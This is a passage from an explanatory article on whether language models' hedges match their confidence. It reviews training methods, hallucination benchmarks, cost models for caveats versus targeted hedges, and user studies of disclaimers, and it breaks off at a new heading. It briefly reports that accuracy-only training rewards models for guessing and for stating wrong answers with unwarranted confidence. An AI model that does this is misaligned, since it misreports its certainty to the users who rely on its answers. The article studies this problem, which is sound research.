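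The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their phrases did not reliably match the probabilities. They did worse on a second scale, which described how uncertain the estimate was. Giving them the key statistics instead of the raw estimates made them less sensitive to the setting but did not fix the mismatch, which suggests that the models have difficulty choosing the words. Most of the nine models were small, though the team also included OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

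A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.8, users could learn what "perhaps" meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions, prompting the models to hedge when uncertain. For each hedge, the paper averages the model's confidence across the sentences containing that hedge, then checks how well this average predicts the model's confidence when it uses the same hedge on new questions.

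GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets, so a user who had learned what its "probably" meant for trivia could be badly wrong about what it meant for mathematics. Most models ranked hedges in a similar order across question sets, but this came largely from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. For many of these models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

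### What models do unprompted

Most users do not ask a chatbot to hedge. In 2024, the GPT and Gemini models in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* produced no hedges under an ordinary prompt, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Sadi and colleagues found some unprompted hedging in the five newer open-weight models they tested, but 75.3% of wrong answers still carried no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Most errors looked like correct answers, so the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

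Questions with a missing detail show whether models hedge when they have to guess. For example, the incomplete version of a question about Geronimo's tribe was "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

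These figures depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" errors contained a weak hedge. Their two raters also agreed poorly on this category at first, with a kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. The team tested no proprietary models and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so leading chatbots may hedge better or worse than the models tested.

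Evidence about the newest proprietary models mostly concerns whether they answer at all. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, asks factual questions and allows models to decline. It defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

so the rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get fully right. In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

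A model with a low hallucination rate can still make many mistakes. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 10. Its rate is 50%. Another gets 40 right, answers 15 wrongly and declines 45. It makes more mistakes, but its rate is only 25%. In practice, too, the models that know the most are not always the most likely to decline when they don't know an answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Neither was among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

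The formula also has no separate term for hedged answers. One model could have a hallucination rate of 4% because it declines almost every question it cannot answer, yet state its few errors with complete confidence. Another could guess often but mark each guess clearly. The second model's wording might be more useful to a user deciding whether to believe "KVOS", but the hallucination rate would not reflect this.

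### How training weakens the link

Training can reward guessing. Sadi and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that tests which score only accuracy encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above 50%.

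Penalties for wrong answers can therefore encourage a model to abstain, but training with them gives it no incentive to hedge. "I'm not sure, but I think it was KVOS" earns the same mark as "KVOS" under either rule. Other incentives may discourage hedging. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a finding that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

Rewarding hedges directly can make them uniform. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, point out that this process tends to settle on a narrow range of outputs, and that faithfulness scores do not penalise repetition. A model could therefore come to use one stock phrase for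 all its doubts. The phrase would still be a targeted hedge if it appeared only on doubtful answers, but readers could not tell from it whether a doubt was slight or serious.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tunes a model on its own answers with hedges added to match its confidence. Eikema and colleagues had a model answer each of 5,654 questions ten times and measured its confidence in each answer by how well that answer agreed with the other nine. They then chose a phrase for each confidence level from a table based on how people interpret such words. A confidence between 0.40 and 0.55 became "possible", between 0.55 and 0.70 "likely", and above 0.90 "certain". Another model worked the phrase into the answer, and the team fine-tuned the original model on the results.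 The training data kept the model's original mix of answers, so in principle the model learned only new wording.

Before training, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, an open model, had a cMFG of 0.52, or 0.58 when prompted to hedge. After training it scored 0.78, and it did almost as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Simply adding a sentence such as "It is likely" to the end of each training answer gave a lower score, 0.73.

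A score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model would earn by giving every answer the same medium hedge. But the model did vary its hedges. It called Woody Allen "very likely" to have directed *Anything Else*, while for *Two of Us* it named a director and called its own suggestion "unlikely". That second answer sounds odd, but it gives the user far more information than a bare name would. Evidence of how closely the hedges followed the model's confidence would be more convincing than the overall score. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with this method still matched their hedges to their confidence poorly when confidence was low, which is when users most need a hedge.

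Liu and colleagues' method first trains a model to attach a numerical confidence to every sentence. The model produces a group of answers to each question. Training rewards each answer for confidence figures that match the agreement among repeated answers, and also for correctness, calibration against the facts and following the format. It then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average.

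The new element is a second judgement. The model also predicts how well its confidence figures match its actual confidence, as a score from 0 to 1, and the team compares this prediction with the measured match:

Z = 1 − (predicted match − measured match)²

If an answer's confidence figures are more faithful than the group average, training multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose the measured match is 0.6. If the model predicted 0.9, Z is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. If it predicted 0.1, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. Among faithful answers, training therefore gives more weight to those whose faithfulness the model predicted more accurately.

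The team trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets, including some on mathematics and science. They used cMFG*, a revision of cMFG that corrects a bias in the scores of models whose confidence covers a narrow range. Their figures are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones. The Brier score here uses the model's confidence as measured by repeated answers, and lower scores are better.

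| Model and training | Faithfulness (cMFG*) | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
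| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning made Qwen3-8B's hedges match its confidence more closely, but the model became less accurate and its confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were correct. This did not happen with Llama, and the results come from a team promoting a rival method, so the decline may depend on the model or on how that team applied the training.

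Metacognitive feedback gave the most faithful results for both models. The second judgement made a large difference for Qwen3-8B and a modest one for Llama. Llama's confidence fitted the facts better after ordinary reinforcement learning. Both small models were also more faithful than GPT-5 (0.61) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though the larger models had a prompt (MetaFaith) to improve their hedging. The larger models still knew more. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of questions correctly and the trained Qwen3-8B 57%, so a user of Qwen3-8B would see more wrong answers, but with hedges that better matched its uncertainty.

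The trained model expresses its confidence as numbers, and a separate language model converts them into hedges such as "probably". Liu and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to avoid repetitive wording and partly so that developers could change the style without retraining.

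## What a constant caveat can and cannot correct

A standing caveat requires one sentence of text, whereas Faithful Uncertainty Tuning required tens of thousands of sampled answers and access to the model's weights. The caveat can lower users' confidence in an AI's answers overall, but it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones.

### Better calibration, same discrimination

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user believes each answer is 90% likely to be right, so the user's Brier score (the average squared error) is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

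The company then adds a standing caveat, and the user's belief in every answer falls to 70%. The user is now perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score improves to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. But the user still believes every answer equally, so AUROC stays at 0.5.

No rewording of the caveat can improve on 0.21. If a share *a* of the answers is right and the user has the same belief *b* in all of them, the Brier score is

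(b − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the penalty for being too confident or not confident enough on average. The caveat reduces it from 0.04 to 0. The second term is 0.21 whatever the user believes, and only a signal that differs between answers can reduce it.

Suppose the model instead hedges 24 of its 30 wrong answers and 14 of its 70 right ones. Of the 38 hedged answers, 14 are right (37%), and of the 62 unhedged answers, 56 are right (90%). A user who knows those rates can trust the unhedged answers more than the hedged ones.

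| Caution | User's belief that an answer is right | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Standing caveat | 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Targeted hedge | 37% if hedged, 90% if not | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The user doesn't need to know the rates exactly. Someone who takes a hedge to mean the answer has a 50% chance of being right still scores 0.15. But someone who barely reacts, and gives hedged answers an 80% chance, scores 0.21, no better than with the standing caveat. People can react strongly enough. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges placed only on an AI's wrong turns cut acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34% and did not significantly change acceptance of right ones.

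An AUROC of 0.80 is realistic for a confidence signal that researchers extract from a model, but optimistic for the hedges that models write unprompted. Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. At those rates, the hedges in this example would fall on about seven wrong answers and eight right ones, and the Brier score would be 0.204. Nearly all of the improvement over a user who starts at 90% would come from correcting the average belief, which a standing caveat can also do.

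### When a lower belief changes a decision

A user who doubts an answer can check it. Suppose that a check costs 1, in time or effort, and always finds the error if there is one, while an uncaught error costs 5. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1/5, or 20%. In general, the user should check when

chance of error > cost of checking / cost of an uncaught error.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* applies the same rule to weather forecasts, so a user should pay for protection if the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent.

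Without a caution, the user in the example puts the chance of error at 10% and checks nothing, so the 30 errors cost 150. With the standing caveat, the user puts it at 30% and checks everything, which costs 100. With the targeted hedge, the user checks only the 38 hedged answers. Those checks cost 38 and the six errors among the unhedged answers cost 30, for a total of 68.

If an uncaught error carries a loss of only 2, the threshold for checking rises to 50%. The caveat still raises the user's estimate of the chance of error from 10% to 30%, but both are below the threshold, so the user checks nothing with or without it, and the errors produce a loss of 60. Hedged answers have a 63% chance of being wrong, so the user checks those and the total loss falls to 50.

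| Cost of an uncaught error | No caution | Standing caveat | Targeted hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 68 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The standing caveat saves this user money only if the threshold is between 10% and 30%, meaning an uncaught error costs 3.3 to 10 times as much as a check. When errors are cheaper than that, the user accepts every answer with or without the caveat. When they are more expensive, even a user who gives each answer a 90% chance of being right should already be checking everything. The targeted hedge helps over a wider range, when an uncaught error costs about 1.6 to 10.3 times as much as a check.

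Real thresholds vary widely. Richardson cites estimates of 12.5% for gritting winter roads and 3% for protecting drying raisins from rain. At the road gritter's threshold, the user in the example would start checking because of the caveat, but at the raisin grower's they would check every answer even without it.

Even where the caveat helps, the user has to check all 70 right answers to catch the 30 wrong ones. Richardson points out that someone who knows only how often an event happens should either always protect against it or never do so. A constant caveat can move a user from never checking to always checking, but it cannot help them decide which answers to check.

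Richardson also derives a limit on how much of the saving from perfect knowledge, compared with the better of always and never checking, a yes-or-no warning can deliver. That fraction is at most the percentage of wrong answers that carry the warning minus the percentage of right answers that do. The maximum is 80% − 20% = 60% for the invented hedges and 13.6% for the rates that Sadi and colleagues found. Only a user whose threshold equals the overall error rate gets this maximum. With Sadi and colleagues' rates, the user in the example would save nothing at either 5 or 2. At 5, the user should check everything because even unhedged answers are wrong 27% of the time, and at 2, the user should check nothing because even hedged answers are wrong only 49% of the time.

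Which answers a user checks matters as well as how many. A user who checked 38 answers at random would miss 18.6 errors on average, for a total loss of 131 when each missed error counts as 5. A user who checked the 38 hedged answers would have a total loss of 68. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* makes this distinction for people choosing between the AI's answer and their own. It divides their losses into *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases. A standing caveat directly affects only reliance loss.

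These calculations also hold only if a check always finds the error. A second look without outside help may be of little use. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people without specialist knowledge to answer difficult multiple-choice questions after reading a model's answer. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

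If a check finds only half of the errors, its benefit halves and the threshold for checking doubles. If each error counts as a loss of 5, the threshold is then 40%, so a user who puts the chance of error at 30% should not check. A caveat that persuaded them to check everything would raise the total loss from 150 to 175. Checking only the hedged answers would still reduce it to 128.

### How added hedges bury the model's own

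Suppose a company wants its chatbot to sound more careful. The model already hedges 24 of its 30 wrong answers and 14 of its 70 right ones with "I'm not sure, but". The company adds a rewriting step that adds the same phrase to a random half of all answers, leaving any that already have it unchanged.

The *likelihood ratio* of a hedge is the share of wrong answers that carry it divided by the share of right answers that do. Before the change, it is 80% / 20% = 4. The odds that an answer is wrong are 30 to 70 before the user sees the wording. A hedge multiplies those odds by 4, making them 120 to 70, which is a 63% chance that the answer is wrong.

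The wrapper adds a hedge to three of the six wrong answers that lacked one and to 28 of the 56 right answers that lacked one. Together, the model and the wrapper hedge 27 of the 30 wrong answers (90%) and 42 of the 70 right ones (60%), so the ratio of the two rates falls to 1.5. If the wrapper hedges every answer, the ratio is 1 and a hedge doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong.

| Answers the wrapper hedges | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | Total cost if errors cost 5 | Total cost if errors cost 2 |
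|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% | 68 | 50 |
| A random tenth | 82% | 28% | 2.9 | 56% | 71 | 55 |
| A random half | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 84 | 60 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% | 100 | 60 |

Even a few added hedges make the ratio considerably worse, because most of the answers the model left unhedged are right, and so most of the added hedges are attached to right answers. An answer that remains unhedged still has a 90% chance of being right, but the user sees only 31 such answers instead of 62, and none once the wrapper hedges everything.

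When hedges are added to answers at random, users cannot recover the original wording, because the added hedges look exactly like the model's own. The diluted version also cannot help users make better decisions than the original would, since anyone with the original could produce it by tossing a coin to decide whether to add a hedge to each answer.

The costs in the table apply only if the user knows how often the system now hedges right answers and how often it hedges wrong ones. A user who doesn't know about the rewriting step may keep treating every hedge as a 63% chance of error. If each error costs 2, that user checks 69 answers at a total cost of 75, compared with 60 if there were no hedges. If the wrapper hedges every answer, the user checks them all and the total cost is 100.

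A model can also dilute its own hedges without a wrapper, if training leaves it in the habit of opening most replies with "I'm not sure, but". The arithmetic is the same whether the model or a wrapper adds the extra hedges. It does not apply to a wrapper that uses a good estimate of error to decide which answers to hedge, because those hedges would fall mostly on wrong answers.

In practice, a model's own hedges may carry less information to begin with. At the rates Sadi and colleagues found, the likelihood ratio starts at 2.2 and falls to 1.1 when a wrapper hedges a random half of all answers. Uniform hedging also removes the contrast between hedged and plain sentences, which is the most informative part of many models' wording. The user is left with only the differences between one hedge and another, which are less stable.

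A footer under the text box need not cause this problem. It also appears with every answer, but users can see that it is separate from the reply, so "I'm not sure, but" still marks the same 38 answers and has a likelihood ratio of 4. The footer can lower users' average belief while the hedges distinguish one answer from another. A company could also put the standing caveat inside the reply if its wording were fixed and easy to recognise, because users could then tell it apart from the hedges. Users might still learn to skip both kinds of caution together, which experiments would need to test.

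### The case for a standing caveat

The best argument for a standing caveat is that people overestimate AI in general, and correcting that does not require access to the model's confidence. Many companies build products on other companies' models and may be unable to get token probabilities. In the example, moving the average belief from 90% to 70% reduces the total loss by 50 when each error counts as a loss of 5, which is more than half of the 82 reduction from the targeted hedge.

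Steyvers and colleagues provide some evidence of the overestimate. They showed 122 participants answers with ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered, participants generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. In a further experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If features such as length inflate confidence in both right and wrong answers, a caution that lowers confidence in both is a sensible remedy.

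The size of the overestimate is less certain. All three models are now old. The team also chose questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Participants who expected the accuracy they were used to would have overestimated the models' accuracy on these questions.

A standing caveat also has the same wording for users who need different corrections. Suppose the AI's answers are right 70% of the time and the caveat lowers everyone's belief by 20 percentage points. A user who starts at 90% ends up at the correct 70%. A user who starts at 70% ends up at 50%, and their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, the same score the overconfident user started with. Some users may not become less confident. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that some participants took AI disclaimers as a sign of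 honesty rather than as a warning.

The correction can also become outdated. If a new model gets 90 of the 100 answers right, a user who gives each answer a 90% chance of being right no longer needs correcting. A caveat that still lowers their estimate to 70% worsens their Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. If each error costs 5, the caveat also leads them to check every answer at a total cost of 100, when accepting them all would have cost 50.

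Companies can partly answer this objection by putting a standing caveat only on topics where the model errs more often. Suppose that 50 of the original 100 questions are on an easy topic, where the model gets 47 right, and 50 are on a hard one, where it gets 23 right. If a caveat on the hard topic leads the user to estimate the model's accuracy on each topic correctly, the Brier score is 0.15. The user checks only the hard topic, and the total loss from checking and errors is 65 if each error counts as 5, slightly less than with the targeted hedge, or 56 if each counts as 2. The company needs test results for each topic but no confidence signal from the model.

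Sadi and colleagues' results suggest that a question's topic can be a better indicator of whether an answer is wrong than a model's own hedges. Their five models were wrong on 57.4% of the specialist questions they answered and 34.0% of the general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. At those rates, a caveat on every specialist question would have had an AUROC of a little over 0.6, compared with 0.56 for the hedges. However, more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary questions.

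A caveat added only on hard topics still does not separate right answers from wrong ones within those topics. It also works only if companies choose the topics by error rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's medical disclaimers, common for mental health and almost absent for drug interactions, did not obviously follow error rates.

A constant caveat could also indirectly help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones, by prompting them to look more closely at clues they already have, such as a step in the reasoning that does not follow. The arithmetic above leaves out this effect because it is based on a user who has only the caveat to go on. The effect may help explain why the fixed disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested improved appropriate reliance for logic questions but not for estimates of the number of beans in a jar.

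All these benefits depend on users continuing to respond to a caution that usually accompanies a right answer. In the example, 70% of the answers with a standing caveat are right, compared with 37% of those with a targeted hedge. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add this problem to the rule for weather warnings. They estimate that responding to the boy's cry costs the villagers $60 in lost work and that a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%. Under this rule, the villagers would face many false alarms, and in the fable they stopped coming after two or three.

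In Roulston and Smith's model, a forecaster issues a warning when the probability of an event reaches a threshold. The share of warnings that people act on is that threshold raised to a power, which is larger for people who are less tolerant of false alarms. If the threshold is zero, the forecaster warns every time and nobody acts. The best threshold is about 58% in a simple version of the model that assumes every probability is equally common, the power is 1, and protection costs very little. If people acted on every warning, the best threshold would be close to zero.

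Roulston and Smith assumed this relationship rather than measuring it, and they say that its true form is poorly understood. But the relationship directly affects the value of a standing caveat. When each error causes a loss of 5, a user who acts on the caveat for half of the answers loses 125 on average instead of 100, and one who has stopped acting on it loses 150, the same as with no caveat.

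## Experiments on standing disclaimers

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that a standing disclaimer makes users believe an answer less and act accordingly. Several teams have tested this by showing people the same AI output with different warnings. Most found that a short disclaimer had little or no effect. One found a benefit on one of two tasks, and another found that a text about AI's limitations made an AI-written article seem more credible.

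### Effects on decisions

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice that ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. They could then change their answer. Some randomly chosen students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

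Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio (the odds of switching with the warning divided by the odds without it) was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the warning, that interval corresponds to a rate with the warning of about 8% to 32%. The trial therefore can't rule out that the warning halves or doubles switching, so "fail" in the title is a stronger claim than the data support.

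The students also had little trust in ChatGPT to begin with. Their average *weight of advice*, which is 0 for someone who ignores advice and 1 for someone who adopts it fully, was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already near a "behavioural floor", too low for a warning to reduce it further. If so, the result is weak evidence about people who trust ChatGPT too much. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the trial could not measure over-reliance. The warning may have had some effect, since among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it (p = .059).

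Clinicians do not always discount ChatGPT this heavily. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% consulted it, and those in the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not test a disclaimer, but a one-line notice would probably not protect physicians from errors that 20 hours of teaching left them open to.

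In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer had more room to reduce overreliance. GPT-4o's advice was right and wrong equally often, and without any caution, participants followed 56% of the unhelpful advice on questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). The disclaimer came at the end of every piece of advice and told participants to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because "I may not have complete information about your context". The researchers added the disclaimer themselves, but the first person made it sound like the model's own doubt.

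For one of two other groups, the team highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, using red for probabilities below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The other group received advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out the conclusion themselves.

Bo and colleagues' main measure was the appropriate reliance ratio, the share of helpful advice followed divided by the share of unhelpful advice followed. On the LSAT questions, following advice meant switching to the recommended option. For estimates of the number of beans in a jar, the team used the weight of advice:

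(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who moves their estimate from 600 to 700 after advice of 800 has a weight of 0.5. The team set three minimum weights for counting an estimate as following the advice. Each cell in the table gives the share of helpful advice followed, then the share of unhelpful advice followed, with the ratio in brackets.

| Task | No caution | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
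|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | 66%, 56% (1.17) | 71%, 44% (1.62) | 52%, 38% (1.35) | 58%, 37% (1.54) |
| Estimates, weight above 0.01 | 91%, 85% (1.07) | 91%, 78% (1.17) | 93%, 77% (1.20) | 67%, 57% (1.18) |
| Estimates, weight above 0.5 | 80%, 61% (1.32) | 74%, 53% (1.38) | 80%, 58% (1.37) | 45%, 45% (1.01) |
| Estimates, weight above 0.99 | 47%, 32% (1.45) | 39%, 21% (1.91) | 30%, 23% (1.34) | 34%, 33% (1.03) |

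The disclaimer raised the LSAT ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). This was the only significant improvement in the ratio, and the evidence for it is fragile. Neither of the two rates behind the ratio changed clearly on its own (p = .2 for helpful advice and .05 for unhelpful advice). The preregistered analysis also did not correct for multiple tests. Three interventions on two tasks make at least six tests of the ratio, and six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 26% of the time even if no intervention had any effect.

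The figures also don't show that the disclaimer was better than the implicit answer, whose LSAT ratio of 1.54 was not significant (p = .09). On the estimation task, the disclaimer did not clearly fail. At the strictest threshold it raised the ratio from 1.45 to 1.91, about as much as on the LSAT questions, but the increase was not significant (p = .2). The ratio barely changed at the other two thresholds.

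The higher ratio did not bring a significant gain in correct answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, and no intervention differed significantly from plain advice. Participants would have reached 62.1% if they had settled on the correct answer whenever either they or GPT-4o had given it. The ratio rose without a significant gain in accuracy partly because Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance. A participant who resists such a switch improves the ratio but is still wrong.

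If the effect is real, it presumably came from participants looking more closely at the advice. The researchers had asked them not to use outside sources, so they could verify the advice, as the disclaimer instructed, only by comparing it with the question. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, while a photograph of a jar gives few clues to whether 700 beans is a better estimate than 850, which would fit a benefit limited to the LSAT task. Participants who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence from following bad LSAT advice than from following good advice (p = .04), which happened in no other group. However, they spent about as long on the advice as participants who saw no caution.

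Highlighting low-probability words did no better than the constant disclaimer, even though the highlights varied from answer to answer. On the LSAT questions, participants who saw the highlights followed unhelpful advice less often (p = .01), but apparently followed helpful advice less often too (p = .1). A low word probability can reflect a choice of phrasing rather than doubt about the conclusion. The researchers had also altered the advice so that half of it was wrong, so the highlighted words did not necessarily mark the errors. Participants who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did participants who saw plain advice.

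### Effects on trust and belief

Other studies measured what people thought of an AI or its text, without asking them to make a decision. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its content might suffer as a result.

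The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot (Cohen's f = 0.07) or how credible they found the information (0.06). Cohen's f is a measure of effect size that, for two equal groups, is half the difference between their means in standard deviations. The team had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter. The disclaimer made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but that effect (0.10) was also below the threshold. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were far more strongly associated with trustworthiness (0.55).

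This null result does not necessarily count against disclaimers, because the information about sunscreen was correct and participants who trusted it less would have been making a mistake. Greussing and colleagues also found that 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on ChatAI's data sources. Excluding them did not substantially change the results, so inattention alone does not explain the lack of an effect.

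In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read either this article or an unrelated one, then rated their agreement with claims about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information. One group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article. Another group read a 174-word passage before the article, explaining why AI text can be biased or false.

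The disclaimer did not significantly change either rating. For agreement with the claims, the data were 5.78 times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence of no effect. For trust, the ratio was 1.57, which is inconclusive. The longer passage lowered trust in AI-generated information, but the article still persuaded people who read the passage about as much as those who read no warning.

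Spearing and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 620 people, in which the article contained invented experts and statistics. A passage about AI's faults again lowered trust but did not significantly reduce agreement with the article's claims (p = .071). A 77-word correction after the article did reduce agreement (p = .008). It told readers that a fact-check had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. When readers received both the passage and the correction, their agreement did not differ significantly from that of people who had never seen the misleading article.

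The correction and the passage did not differ significantly in effect, so the experiment is only weak evidence that corrections work better. The passage could precede any AI text, but writing the correction required knowing what was wrong with this article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had become sceptical of AI still lacked the knowledge to find the flaws themselves.

A more elaborate warning can lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chatbot window. The other four groups, 384 people in all, first worked through cards about AI. Each risk card described one risk of language models, gave an example of a bad answer in a health conversation and explained what was wrong with it. These participants had to wait five seconds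 on each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information, and they wrote a short reflection after each set of cards. All five groups then viewed the same five health conversations, with answers from ChatGPT.

On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 with the one-line disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Extra cards on how language models work made no significant difference. Participants' confidence in deciding when to use a language model for health questions did not differ significantly, averaging 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the disclaimer. In their written reflections, many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

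Every participant received a caution of some kind, so the experiment does not show whether "AI can make mistakes" is better than no caution. Zhou and colleagues did not measure behaviour or compare trust with the accuracy of the answers, so average trust of 2.73 could be closer to the right level than 3.13, or too low. Participants who had just spent several minutes rating and writing about AI's risks may also have felt they were supposed to report less trust.

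An exploratory analysis was more encouraging. The cards lowered trust most among participants who knew least about language models, and in the group with only the disclaimer, the least knowledgeable participants had the highest trust. However, the cards increased confidence in deciding when to rely on AI only among the more knowledgeable participants. The analysis measured knowledge with two quiz questions, so both findings need to be replicated.

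The effect also depended on what participants needed. The cards reduced their preference for a language model over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition. For emotional companionship, the cards had no significant effect on this preference, and participants favoured the language model whether or not they had seen the cards.

### When a disclaimer raises trust

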